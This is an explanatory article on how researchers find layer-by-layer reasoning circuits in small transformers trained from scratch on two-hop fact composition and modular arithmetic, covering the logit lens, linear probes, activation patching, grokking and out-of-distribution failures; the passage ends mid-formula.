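# Layer-by-layer reasoning circuits in transformers trained from scratch on composition and multi-step arithmetic

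## What a layer-by-layer reasoning circuit is and how researchers look for one

A transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models, predicts what comes next in a text. Some predictions take more than one step. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Barack's wife is born in ...". A person would recall that Barack's wife is Michelle, then that Michelle was born in 1964, though the name Michelle appears in neither the question nor the answer. A short chain of sums also has intermediate results. If a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 and c = 1 + d, a person would find that a is 10 and d is 15 before finding that c is 16.

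A language model can write out such middle values before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. When it reaches an answer that needs several steps without writing any of them out, this is called implicit reasoning. Researchers can then ask where in the network, if anywhere, a middle value such as Michelle or the 15 is represented.

A transformer is a stack of layers. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. In the tidiest arrangement, a staged layer circuit, earlier layers compute the first step's result and later layers use it for the next step. A network could instead store the whole question with its answer, linking Barack-wife-born to 1964 without using Michelle as an intermediate step. It could also use a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on the training pattern without performing the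 intended steps. In the chain of sums above, for example, adding 4, 6, 5 and 1 in any order gives 16 without computing a or d. All of these methods produce the right answer, so researchers cannot distinguish them by test score.

An atomic fact is a single stored fact of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Barack, wife, Michelle). A hop is one lookup of an atomic fact within a chain, so asking when Barack's wife was born is a two-hop query. The bridge entity is the answer to the first hop and the starting point of the second, in this case Michelle. An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts by a rule, as does the fact that Barack's wife was born in 1964.

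### What happens inside a transformer

The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Wang and colleagues give every entity and every relation its own token, so their version of the query is three tokens: Barack, wife, born. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in their model), and each layer in turn updates that vector. This running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

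Each layer does two things to it. Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have often traced the recall of stored facts to these blocks. Both add their output to the stream and leave what was there in place. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

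$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. After the top layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest score is the prediction.

In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "Barack" therefore cannot contain anything about "wife", and Michelle could first appear at the token "wife". The model has to output the year at "born", the last position.

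This design fixes the number of sequential steps available for multi-step reasoning. Layer 5 can only work on what layers 1 to 4 have produced, and an eight-layer model has eight rounds of attention and feed-forward computation for each prediction, whether the query has two hops or twenty. A longer input adds positions, but the network processes them in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show that constant-depth circuits can simulate a transformer under mild limits on numerical precision. They trace this restriction to the same parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes the limit in terms of a single forward pass, whose depth does not depend on the length of the input. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that padding the input with blank tokens lets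 a transformer compute more, but only by adding parallel width, not serial steps. Chain of thought gets around the limit because each written token is fed back into the first layer and passes through all the layers again.

The second consequence is that where a fact is stored limits when the model can use it. Each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights, which a forward pass uses once. Suppose the fact (Michelle, born, 1964) is stored only in the feed-forward weights of layer 2, but the model first computes the name Michelle in layer 5. Layer 2 has already run, so the second lookup can succeed only if layer 6 or higher also stores the fact. Likewise, a fact stored only in layer 7 can't help a lookup that has to happen in layer 3. A model can therefore complete "Michelle was born in" correctly and still be unable to use the fact as the second hop of a chain. Wang and colleagues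 attribute the failures they observe on unfamiliar combinations to this limitation.

### Why researchers train the model from scratch

Nobody can be sure what a pretrained model (one trained on large amounts of ordinary text) has seen. Barack, his wife and 1964 surely appear together in many documents, so a model may complete the sentence from that association without looking up Michelle. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) say they avoid factual questions altogether because entities that occur together in the training text can inflate apparent reasoning ability.

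Training a small model from random weights on invented data removes the doubt. Wang and colleagues generate a random network of facts in which each entity has 20 relations, each leading to another entity picked at random. The bridge is then the only connection between the start of a chain and its end. They train the model on all the atomic facts and a random portion of the two-hop answers, then test it on two-hop queries held back from training, which it cannot answer by recalling those queries.

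Arithmetic takes a little more care, because a test problem can contain part of a training problem. If "f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f" appears in training, a model might remember the value of s and reuse it for b in "a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5", skipping the first two steps. Lin and colleagues therefore remove test problems whose opening calculations overlap with a training problem beyond the first step, even if the variable names differ. They also do all arithmetic modulo 23, so counting wraps round to 0 after 22. This keeps every number a single token and avoids the difficulty of calculating with large numbers.

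Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) stress another advantage of training from scratch in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. When a model fails, the experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as the number of layers or the amount of data, to find out which was responsible. This is mostly impossible with a finished pretrained model.

The drawback is that these small models are far removed from real language models. Wang and colleagues concede this, but argue that solid results from a controlled setting are more useful than claims closer to practice that rest on unchecked data. That seems right for the question of whether a transformer *can* form a staged layer circuit, and what it takes. But experiments on small models can't show whether large pretrained models actually form one.

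### Reading a state with the logit lens

The simplest tool is the logit lens. A transformer's output matrix turns the top-layer vector into scores for tokens, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. To use it on the two-hop query, a researcher runs the model on "Barack, wife, born", saves the vector at "wife" after layer 5, applies the model's final normalization and then the output matrix, and looks at which tokens score highest. If Michelle scores highest, the vector resembles one that would make the model output Michelle.

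Wang and colleagues do this for 300 queries and average the reciprocal of the bridge entity's rank, which is 1 if the entity comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity ranks high at that position after layer 5.

The lens needs no training, and anyone can read its output. But it relies on the middle layers using the same format as the top of the network, and often they don't. A middle layer could represent Michelle in a form the output matrix cannot decode, so failing to find her is weak evidence that she is absent. A refinement, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by matching the model's final prediction, and Barez and colleagues report that it misses intermediate computation even more than the plain version does. For a two-hop query, this pulls the reading towards the final answer, 1964, in the layers where one hopes to see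 Michelle.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe drops the assumption about format and learns the format from examples. The experimenter freezes the model, runs it on a large number of queries, saves the vector at a chosen layer and position, and labels each vector with the bridge entity that the query is known to have. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the vector:

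$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

The probe's accuracy on vectors held out from its training shows how easily one can recover the bridge from that layer and position. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the bridge can be recovered. Yao and colleagues make such a map for queries with up to four hops, using a separate probe for each entity along the chain. They train the probes on 80% of the test queries and evaluate them on the remaining 20%. With 100 candidates per hop, guessing would score 1%.

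Because a probe is trained, it can learn to do part of the computation itself. After layer 1, the vector at "wife" might contain both "Barack" and "wife" with no lookup done yet, and a powerful enough probe could memorize that this pair means Michelle. This is the main argument for keeping the probe simple. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, reports the common view that a more complex probe risks inferring features the network does not use. Barez and colleagues describe a useful check, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores nearly as well as the first, the high score reflects the probe's capacity and reveals little about the model. For two-hop queries, it would also make sense to exclude some pairs of person and relation from the probe's training entirely.

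According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, but a failed one is poor evidence that it's missing, because a different classifier might have found it.

However, even a flawless probe can't establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. Probing measures whether information is available in a representation, which is different from whether it is causally used (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). In the two-hop task, for example, the model also trains on the atomic fact, where the input is "Barack, wife" and the correct output is Michelle. Attention only looks backward, so the vector at "wife" is the same whether or not "born" follows, and it has to lead to Michelle either way. We should therefore expect to find Michelle there even in a model that has memorized every two-hop answer and never uses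 her to produce one. Wang and colleagues observe something very close to this early on, when their model already fits its training data but fails on new two-hop queries. At that stage, the bridge is readable at layer 5 but has very little influence on the answer.

### Changing a state with activation patching

To find out whether the model uses Michelle to produce the year, researchers have to change its internal representation of her and check whether the year changes. Activation patching, which some papers call causal tracing, does this by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another.

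Suppose the training facts also include that Barack's mother is Ann and that Ann was born in 1942. The test then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "Barack, wife, born" and record the answer, 1964.
2. Run it on "Barack, mother, born", which gives 1942, and save the vector at "mother" after layer 5.
3. Run the first query again, but overwrite the vector at "wife" after layer 5 with the saved one, and let layers 6 to 8 finish the computation.

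If the answer changes from 1964, the upper layers depended on something in that vector that differs between the two queries, and if it stays the same, they did not. Wang and colleagues define the causal strength of the connection as the share of queries for which the top answer changes. A change to 1942 is better evidence than a change to another year, which might only mean that the patch disrupted the computation.

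Still, the saved vector may contain the word "mother" as well as the name Ann, and the swap moves both. To separate their effects, one can run a control that takes the vector from "Malia, mother, born" instead, since Malia's mother is also Michelle. If the upper layers only use the bridge entity, the answer should still be 1964, even though both the person and the relation have changed. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to sums. They start with a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 and change the numbers to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, which keeps d at 15. They compare this with a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, which changes d to 9. If the model uses d as an intermediate step, the first change should stop having an effect once d has been computed, while the second should still have one.

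The direction of the copy affects what one learns. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish noising from denoising. Noising copies a state from the wrong query into the right one, which tests whether the state it replaces is necessary for the answer. Denoising copies a state from the right query into the wrong one, which tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Neither result implies the other. For example, the second hop needs both Michelle and "born", so spoiling either one ruins the answer, but if both are wrong, restoring Michelle alone brings back nothing. The opposite happens when two routes lead to the same result. A half-trained model might have memorized the query *and* have a working staged layer circuit. The memorized route would then still supply 1964 after the circuit was spoiled, so a patch with no effect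 is ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda cite cases in larger models where backup components restored about 70% of the effect that researchers had knocked out.

A positive result also has limits. It concerns only the difference between the two queries, so swapping "wife" for "mother" doesn't show how the model handles "born". The patched vector may also be combined with activations it would never occur with in normal operation, so the output may change because of the mismatch rather than the vector's content. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks, along with the risk that one patch changes several correlated quantities at once. It calls for several kinds of intervention that agree, including on examples not used to find the circuit. Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a proposed circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically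 explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

The sizes of patching effects are also hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues count changed answers, Yao and colleagues measure the drop in the correct answer's probability, and Lin and colleagues measure the relative drop in its raw score, before the model converts it to a probability. Readers can still compare the pattern of effects across layers and positions.

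### Grokking, and when to look

These measurements also depend on when in training researchers take them. Grokking is generalization that appears only long after the model has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, which studied networks trained on small, artificially generated algorithmic tasks.

Two snapshots of the same model can both score near 100% on the training data but work quite differently inside. A researcher who stops training when the training score levels off may find memorization and wrongly conclude that the architecture cannot do better. Wang and colleagues therefore keep training far past that point and repeat the logit lens and the patching on a series of snapshots to watch their two-hop circuit form.

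### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Generalization can be tested in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). An ID test uses new items that come from the same facts, forms or lengths as those combined in training. For Wang and colleagues, this means a two-hop query the model has never seen, built from facts that were used in other two-hop training examples. An OOD test uses items outside the training pattern, and the OOD tests in these studies depart from that pattern in three ways.

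One out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses facts that were never combined in training. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of their atomic facts. The model trains on each one individually, but none appears in a two-hop training example. The OOD queries chain these facts together.

Another test uses longer chains than those in training. Lin and colleagues train on sums of one to five steps and test on sums of six and seven steps, with the same kind of step throughout.

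The remaining case is new forms, where the layout changes but the number of steps stays the same. A model that has always seen *a* defined before *d*, and *d* before *c*, might get the same three lines in reverse, or a variable after a minus sign where it had mostly seen numbers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) draws similar distinctions for models that do write out their steps, and varies task, length and format separately.

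Success at one kind of OOD generalization is little evidence of success at another. Lin and colleagues' model, trained on sums whose lines always come in the order of calculation, does well on chains longer than any in its training data. Wang and colleagues' model scores zero on two-hop queries about facts it has memorized perfectly. Both papers classify these results under OOD generalization.

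## Two-hop composition learned by grokking

Most later experiments on two-hop composition copy the set-up of Wang and colleagues, often including the number of entities. Their random network has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 relations per entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. They set aside 5% of these facts (2,000) for the OOD test and build all the two-hop training examples from the other 38,000, the ID set.

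Those 38,000 facts can form about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 ID queries, because each fact ends at an entity, and on average 19 of that entity's 20 facts are also in the ID set. Wang and colleagues vary how many of these queries the training data includes, which they measure by the inferred-to-atomic ratio φ, the number of two-hop facts in training divided by the number of ID atomic facts. In their main run φ is 7.2, which gives 273,600 two-hop facts, or about 38% of the possible ones.

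Every two-hop fact uses one atomic fact as its first hop and one as its second, so the ratio φ is also the average number of times an ID fact appears in each position in the training data. At φ = 7.2, for example, the fact that Michelle was born in 1964 might be the second hop for Barack's wife, Malia's mother and about five other routes to Michelle.

### The training curves

The model is a standard GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers and 12 attention heads per layer. It learns to predict the last entity of every fact, atomic or two-hop.

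After about 14,000 training steps, the model gets over 99% of both the atomic facts and the two-hop training facts right. At 512 examples per step, that is roughly 23 passes through the data. Up to this point, its accuracy on new ID queries never exceeds 9.2%, even though it has learned both facts needed to answer each one. Guessing among 2,000 entities would score 0.05%, so the model already generalizes a little.

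With further training, ID accuracy continues to rise and approaches 100% at around 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as the model took to fit its training data. OOD accuracy stays at zero through 2 million steps, or more than 3,000 passes through data containing every atomic fact that the OOD queries need. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers having no copy of facts that training never used as a second hop.

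Larger models show the same pattern. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the same paper by Wang, Yue and colleagues, includes curves for models with 24 and 36 layers. These models need fewer training steps than the eight-layer model but still fail on every OOD query.

The result also doesn't depend on each entity having its own token. Real names usually take several tokens, and different people's names can share tokens. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues give each entity a first and last name, with up to 40 entities sharing each first or last name. More sharing delays generalization but never prevents it. After grokking, a linear probe on the layer-5 vector at the first relation identifies the bridge entity's last name perfectly, so that vector encodes more than the first token of the bridge's name.

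Other researchers have obtained the same curves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at φ = 7.2. Their model reached near-perfect training accuracy first and perfect ID accuracy much later. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a much smaller network of 200 entities and 20 relations. With the original kind of training data, their model's OOD accuracy also stayed near zero.

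### Tracing the circuit state by state

For the query "Barack, wife, born", the circuit that Wang and colleagues find after grokking works like this:

1. The lower layers look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the vector at "wife" represents Michelle.
2. Meanwhile, the vector at "born" stays much as it was. At layer 5 it still represents the relation "born".
3. Between layers 5 and 8, the upper layers combine Michelle with "born" and look up 1964, which appears in the final vector at "born".

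Wang and colleagues worked this out from snapshots of a model trained at φ = 9.0. They examined queries from the training set, which the model answers correctly at every snapshot after it has fitted the data. Any change inside the model during grokking is therefore a change in how it reaches the same answer.

They start with nine states, the vectors at the input, layer 5 and layer 8 for each of the three tokens, and remove those that don't matter. They remove the layer-8 vectors at "Barack" and "wife" because no later layer could carry information from them to "born". They also remove the layer-5 vector at "Barack" because patching it after grokking has little effect on the answer. Everything the upper layers use must then come from the layer-5 vectors at "wife" and "born".

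The logit lens decodes "Michelle" from the vector at "wife". After grokking, replacing that vector with one from a query with a different first relation often changes the answer. This swap alone doesn't show whether the name or the relation caused the change.

Zhang and colleagues run the necessary control by substituting a vector for the same bridge entity from another atomic fact. They also replace the vector at the second relation with one from a query that has a different answer, in case the original answer was already present there. Early in training, the model rarely gives the right answer after this swap, but its success rate rises with its accuracy on new ID queries. Replacing the bridge vector with random noise lowers performance, so the model isn't ignoring that position. These results are good evidence that the upper layers come to use the identity of the bridge entity, regardless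 of which fact led to it.

After grokking, the logit lens still shows the relation itself in the layer-5 vector at "born", and changing "Barack" or "wife" in the input does not change the vector's top-ranked token. This suggests that the model is not recalling a memorized answer to the whole query. "Born" is the last token, so attention could bring in information about "Barack" and "wife" from the first layer on, and a model that had memorized the query could recognize the combination and output 1964 without any intermediate step. Weaker traces of the other two words could still be in the vector, because the measure only registers changes in the top-ranked token.

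The evidence for the second lookup is less direct. Michelle and "born" are present at layer 5 and 1964 at layer 8, so the lookup must happen in between. Zhang and colleagues' logit-lens results fit this. In their model, the probability of the relation at the last token also falls after layer 5, while the probability of the answer rises. Wang and colleagues locate the intermediate results and show which of them the answer depends on, but only at the level of whole vectors. They do not identify which attention heads or feed-forward weights perform either lookup.

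Only part of this circuit forms during grokking. When grokking begins, Michelle can already be read from the vector at "wife", but that vector's influence on the answer grows greatly as training continues. Over the same period, the relation "born" becomes easier to read from its own layer-5 vector. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first lookup is already in place and that grokking builds the second in the upper layers. They think that before the second lookup forms, the model mostly goes straight from the three input tokens to the memorized answer.

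The patching effects change smoothly from one snapshot to the next. So this model develops its second lookup gradually, even though grokking can look like a sudden jump in accuracy on a plot with a compressed time axis.

### Why the model stops relying on memorization

Wang and colleagues use circuit efficiency to explain why a model would change its method when it already answers every training query correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues had proposed this idea in 2023 to explain grokking in general. Two circuits can fit the same training data, but one may need to store less. If training also favours small weights, it should gradually shift the model towards that circuit.

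Wang and colleagues use the number of stored facts as a rough measure of each circuit's complexity. At φ = 7.2, a memorizing circuit stores 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop facts separately, or 313,600 in total. The generalizing circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of every atomic fact that serves as a second hop. The 2,000 OOD facts never serve as second hops in training, so the total is at most 78,000, about a quarter of what memorization requires.

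In general, if A is the number of atomic facts and 95% of them are ID, the two totals are

$$N_{\mathrm{mem}} = A + 0.95\,\varphi A, \qquad N_{\mathrm{gen}} \le 2A.$$

Raising φ by 1 adds 38,000 two-hop facts to memorize in a network of 2,000 entities, but it adds almost nothing to the generalizing circuit, because one upper-layer copy of "Michelle, born, 1964" works for every chain that passes through Michelle. Nearly all the copies are already necessary at the lowest ratio tested, φ = 3.6, because random sampling would use about 97% of ID facts as a second hop at least once.

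The following counts apply the formula to the six ratios in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

| φ | Two-hop facts in training | Share of possible ID queries | Facts to memorize | Compared with 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 176,800 | 2.2 times |
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | 3.1 times |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 3.9 times |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | 4.8 times |
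| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 518,800 | 6.5 times |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 9.1 times |

The measured speeds follow this order, with faster generalization at higher ratios. At φ = 18.0, the model reaches 96.7% ID accuracy before it finishes fitting the training data, so the long delay that defines grokking disappears. However, the training set at this ratio contains nearly every possible ID query, so the test covers only the few that remain.

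Raising φ with a fixed number of entities also makes the training set larger. Earlier explanations of grokking proposed that a model starts to generalize once its training data passes a critical size. To separate the effect of φ from that of dataset size, Wang and colleagues held φ at 9.0 and trained on networks of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The gap between fitting the training set and generalizing to new ID queries stayed about the same when measured in passes through the data, though each pass takes more steps on a larger dataset. OOD accuracy stayed at zero in all three.

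The formula predicts this because A appears in both totals. Making the network five times larger multiplies both by five and leaves their ratio unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the training data matters more than its amount.

They also test weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A memorized answer survives only if training keeps restoring the weights behind it. Once the generalizing circuit also produces 1964, the memorized route contributes less to getting the answer right, so training restores it less. Stronger decay should therefore speed up the shift to the generalizing circuit. In runs at φ = 9.0 with decay settings of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, models did generalize faster with stronger decay.

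The effect of weight decay is important evidence because the results for φ alone have another possible explanation. With a higher ratio, each fact appears as a second hop more often in training, and this extra practice could speed up learning even if the two circuits never competed. It would also explain why the number of entities makes little difference, since the average fact still appears as a second hop φ times per pass. But extra practice gives no reason to expect faster generalization from stronger weight decay. Circuit efficiency explains all three results, though extra practice may well contribute too.

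The count is still only a proxy. It assumes that every fact takes equal resources to store, and it can't be used to predict how many training steps the change will take or to explain why memorization comes first.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on atomic facts speeds up learning but is not necessary. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, because in Wang and colleagues' network, 273,600 two-hop facts would still reduce to at most 38,000 first-hop lookups and 38,000 second-hop lookups, even if no training example gave the bridge entity as an answer.

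A single value of φ works well for a random network, where every relation appears in chains about equally often. Relations in real facts are less evenly distributed, so *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) defines the ratio separately for each relation and calls a collection of facts generalizable only if every ratio exceeds a minimum. That minimum depends on the model and its training set-up. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Abramov et al. found that natural text often has too few connected facts to reach it.

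### Whether the circuit depends on grokking

According to Wang and colleagues, the model memorizes first and builds the circuit during the long training that follows. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute that grokking brings a new way of reasoning. They report that models follow the same path on in-distribution data before and after grokking, and that grokking and the circuit can each occur without the other.

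Unlike Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues use looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers more than once, so the weights that perform the first lookup are available again for the second. Wang and colleagues had found that sharing weights between the first four and last four layers eventually lets a model generalize to OOD queries, and He and colleagues study this later improvement. As in Wang and colleagues' work, there are 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts with a 95:5 split. He and colleagues set φ to 18.0.

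The logit lens shows whether the correct bridge entity appears in the middle layers when the model answers an OOD query. In the ordinary run, the model fits its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it begins to produce the correct bridge entity consistently but often still cannot complete the query. It gradually learns to use the bridge entity, and OOD performance stabilizes only after a million steps.

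He and colleagues then train another model with extra two-hop queries. For each OOD fact that the test uses as a first hop, they add a training query with an ID fact after it. For each OOD fact that the test uses as a second hop, they add one with an ID fact before it. Training still never combines two OOD facts, but it now includes each fact in the position the test requires. Within 300,000 steps, the correct bridge appears in the middle layers for every test query that the model answers correctly. The ordinary run reaches the same pattern much later.

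He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early for facts that are combined in training, and that the long training afterward connects the remaining facts to it. They argue that with enough two-hop examples, training can stop once the model has fitted its training data. When such examples are scarce, longer training may be unavoidable.

This conflicts with Wang and colleagues less than it first appears to, because the two groups use "grokking" differently. In the standard model, it means the delayed rise in *ID* accuracy, while He and colleagues use it for the delayed rise in *OOD* accuracy, which the standard model never shows. Their "non-grokked" model may therefore already handle ID queries well. This should be expected at φ = 18.0, since even Wang and colleagues' standard model reached 96.7% ID accuracy before it finished fitting the training data. Testing whether a circuit exists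 before ID grokking would require a lower ratio, such as 7.2 or 9.0, where training accuracy is good for a long time while ID accuracy remains poor.

Sharing weights also removes the need to store facts twice. The standard model needs up to 38,000 extra copies of facts in its upper layers before its second lookup works for all ID facts. A looped model instead has to learn to process its shared layers' own representation of Michelle as it would the input token "Michelle". By the same count as before, its generalizing circuit could store as few as 40,000 facts, compared with 724,000 for memorization at φ = 18.0. If circuit efficiency matters, we should expect this circuit to form especially early. He et al. caution that their conclusions may not extend to transformers with separate weights in each layer.

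Another reason for caution is that He et al. identify a path by whether the bridge appears in the logit lens. Two models can look the same by this measure and still use the bridge to different degrees, as Wang et al.'s model did before and after grokking. Patching both models would be a stronger test.

Still, their results expose a gap in the efficiency argument. In the looped model, OOD accuracy keeps improving long after the model has fitted its training data. The training data never included the OOD two-hop answers, so the model has no memorized copies of them to discard. A single format for all facts may be more efficient than treating the ID facts separately, but counting stored facts doesn't show this.

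He and colleagues find evidence that grokking can happen without the circuit by changing the extra training examples. This time they add only the queries that use OOD facts as a second hop. OOD accuracy again rises long after the model has fitted its training data, as in grokking, but the correct bridge does not appear in the middle layers when the model answers. They call this "fake grokking".

A negative result from the logit lens is inconclusive, but He and colleagues also find a difference in behaviour. They train the models further on 2,000 new atomic facts, along with 8,000 of the old ID facts and the two-hop queries that follow from those old facts. The fake-grokked models memorize the new facts but do not learn to combine them with the old ones. This supports the view that they answer by some other method, which He and colleagues do not identify. A delayed rise in accuracy is therefore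 poor evidence of a staged layer circuit unless someone has also examined the model's internal states. Wang and colleagues avoid this weakness by supporting their claim with patching as well as the accuracy curve.

The models that did form the circuit transfer only part of it to the new facts. If a new fact comes first in a query, they can often find the bridge and complete the second hop with an old fact immediately. If the new fact comes second, they still find the right bridge but fail to give the answer. Even with shared weights, they can use new facts in the second hop only after either another long period of training or many more examples that combine those facts.

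## Why the circuit fails on facts never used as a second step

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, every OOD query chains two facts that the model knows perfectly, yet the model never gets one right. They explain this by where the model stores its facts, in four steps:

1. The lower layers find the bridge entity, which appears by about layer 5, so the second lookup has to happen in the layers above.
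2. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store. They need a second copy.
3. Training builds that copy only if it helps with the training data. It does help for a fact that serves as a second hop in training. For a fact that the model only sees alone, the lower layers already give the answer, and a second copy would add nothing.
4. OOD facts never serve as a second hop in training, so the upper layers have no copy of them.

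The patching results from the two-hop experiments support the first step. Wang and colleagues also found that the layer-5 vectors still represent the bridge entity and the second relation on OOD queries, as they do on ID queries. The computation therefore seems intact up to layer 5, and the fault lies in later layers.

The third step is an inference, because the measurements don't locate individual facts in the weights. The case for a missing copy therefore depends on whether the predictions of that explanation hold.

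### A task that needs only one copy

If the problem is where facts are stored, it should disappear in a task where the lower layers can retrieve both facts. Wang and colleagues test this with comparisons. They create 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, which gives 20,000 atomic facts. Each attribute has one of 20 ordered values. A query names an attribute and two entities, as in "age, Ann, Bob", and the answer is "younger", "contemporary" or "older". The training comparisons leave out 10% of the atomic facts, and the OOD test uses comparisons between pairs of those facts.

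The same kind of eight-layer transformer again fits its training data long before it can answer new ID queries, but this time it also learns to answer the OOD queries.

In the comparison circuit, neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers do both in parallel. By layer 5, the vector at "Ann" represents Ann's age and the vector at "Bob" represents Bob's. Patching confirms that Bob's vector does not depend on Ann. The vector at "age" meanwhile represents the three possible answers, and the upper layers compare the two ages and select one. The circuit works on OOD facts because it needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and training on atomic facts provides that copy.

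The contrast shows that a standard transformer can sometimes apply a learned rule to facts that appeared only on their own in training. But the two tasks differ in more than the timing of their lookups. In the comparison task, the upper layers only need to handle 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of values. At φ = 7.2 there are 129,600 training comparisons, so each pair appears about 324 times on average. The upper layers don't need to store facts about particular people, whereas in composition they must store when Michelle was born. The success on comparisons is therefore consistent with the missing-copy explanation, but also with any other explanation in which the upper layers haven't been trained to use individual OOD facts.

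### Testing each hop separately

Wang and colleagues' OOD queries use an OOD fact for both hops, so we can't tell from a score of zero which hop fails. Their explanation predicts that only the second hop fails. Ye and colleagues test this by sorting two-hop queries into four splits, each named with two letters. The first letter marks whether the first hop's fact was inside (I) or outside (O) the set of facts combined in training, and the second letter marks the same for the second hop's fact.

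Zhang and colleagues use the same splits, and both groups keep Wang and colleagues' main set-up. The table gives the approximate number of possible queries in each split and the accuracy Zhang and colleagues' model reached in a run of 3.5 million steps.

| Split | First hop's fact | Second hop's fact | Possible queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | 722,000 | about 100% on new queries |
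| OI | OOD | ID | 38,000 | over 80% |
| IO | ID | OOD | 38,000 | near zero |
| OO | OOD | OOD | 2,000 | near zero |

The OI and IO rows are the clearest comparison because every query contains exactly one OOD fact and only its position differs. The model learns to use such a fact as the first hop but never as the second.

Ye and colleagues find the same pattern and divide training into three phases. The model memorizes its training data, then learns to answer new II queries, and much later learns to answer OI queries. Wang and colleagues' OOD test could not detect this last phase because all its queries were OO.

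Ye and colleagues also produced this failure in some ID facts by removing every training query that used them as a second hop, while keeping those that used them as a first hop. The model then failed on new queries that needed one of these facts for the second hop, but its accuracy on other queries did not change. The result was the same whether or not the training data also included atomic facts. This is strong evidence for the third step of the missing-copy explanation, because the experimenters changed only the role in which the facts appeared.

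At one checkpoint early in the second phase, the model was more accurate on queries whose second fact had appeared more often as the second hop in training. This suggests that seeing facts more often in that position contributes to the faster learning at higher φ, alongside circuit efficiency.

### How OOD facts become usable as a first hop

The vector at "wife" is the same whether or not "born" follows, so training on the atomic fact also trains the first hop's lookup, at the same position and in the same layers. Training on an atomic fact does not train the second hop's lookup in this way.

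This alone does not explain why OI queries start working long after II queries do, so something else must develop first. Ye and colleagues looked for it in the layer-5 vector at the first relation.

They first used a stricter form of activation patching to confirm that this vector represents the bridge entity. Suppose they save the vector at "wife" from "Barack, wife, born" and insert it at "boss" in the query "Carl, boss, birthplace". The patch counts as successful only if the model outputs Michelle's birthplace. Neither original query has that answer, so a success can't come from copying an answer along with the vector or merely disrupting the computation. The success rate is highest at the first relation in the middle layers. During the memorization phase, it is close to zero everywhere.

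Being able to read the bridge entity from the vector doesn't explain the phases. The logit lens already finds the right entity in 92.1% of vectors from ID facts during memorization, when the model can't yet combine facts in new ways. In the second phase, it finds the right entity in 98.8% of vectors from ID facts and 81.3% of those from OOD facts, a gap far too small to explain why the model still fails on OI queries. Ye and colleagues conclude that ID and OOD facts don't differ significantly at this stage. That is true of a second test, in which they insert the vector into another query and let the model finish processing it (99.9% against 98.6%), but not of the logit lens.

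What changes along with accuracy is how similar the vectors for the same entity are. Michelle is the answer to about 20 atomic facts, such as Barack's wife and Malia's mother, and each produces its own layer-5 vector. For a bridge entity $b$, let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the vectors from ID facts and $c_b$ their average. Ye and colleagues define the entity's cohesion as

$$\mathrm{cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, c_b),$$

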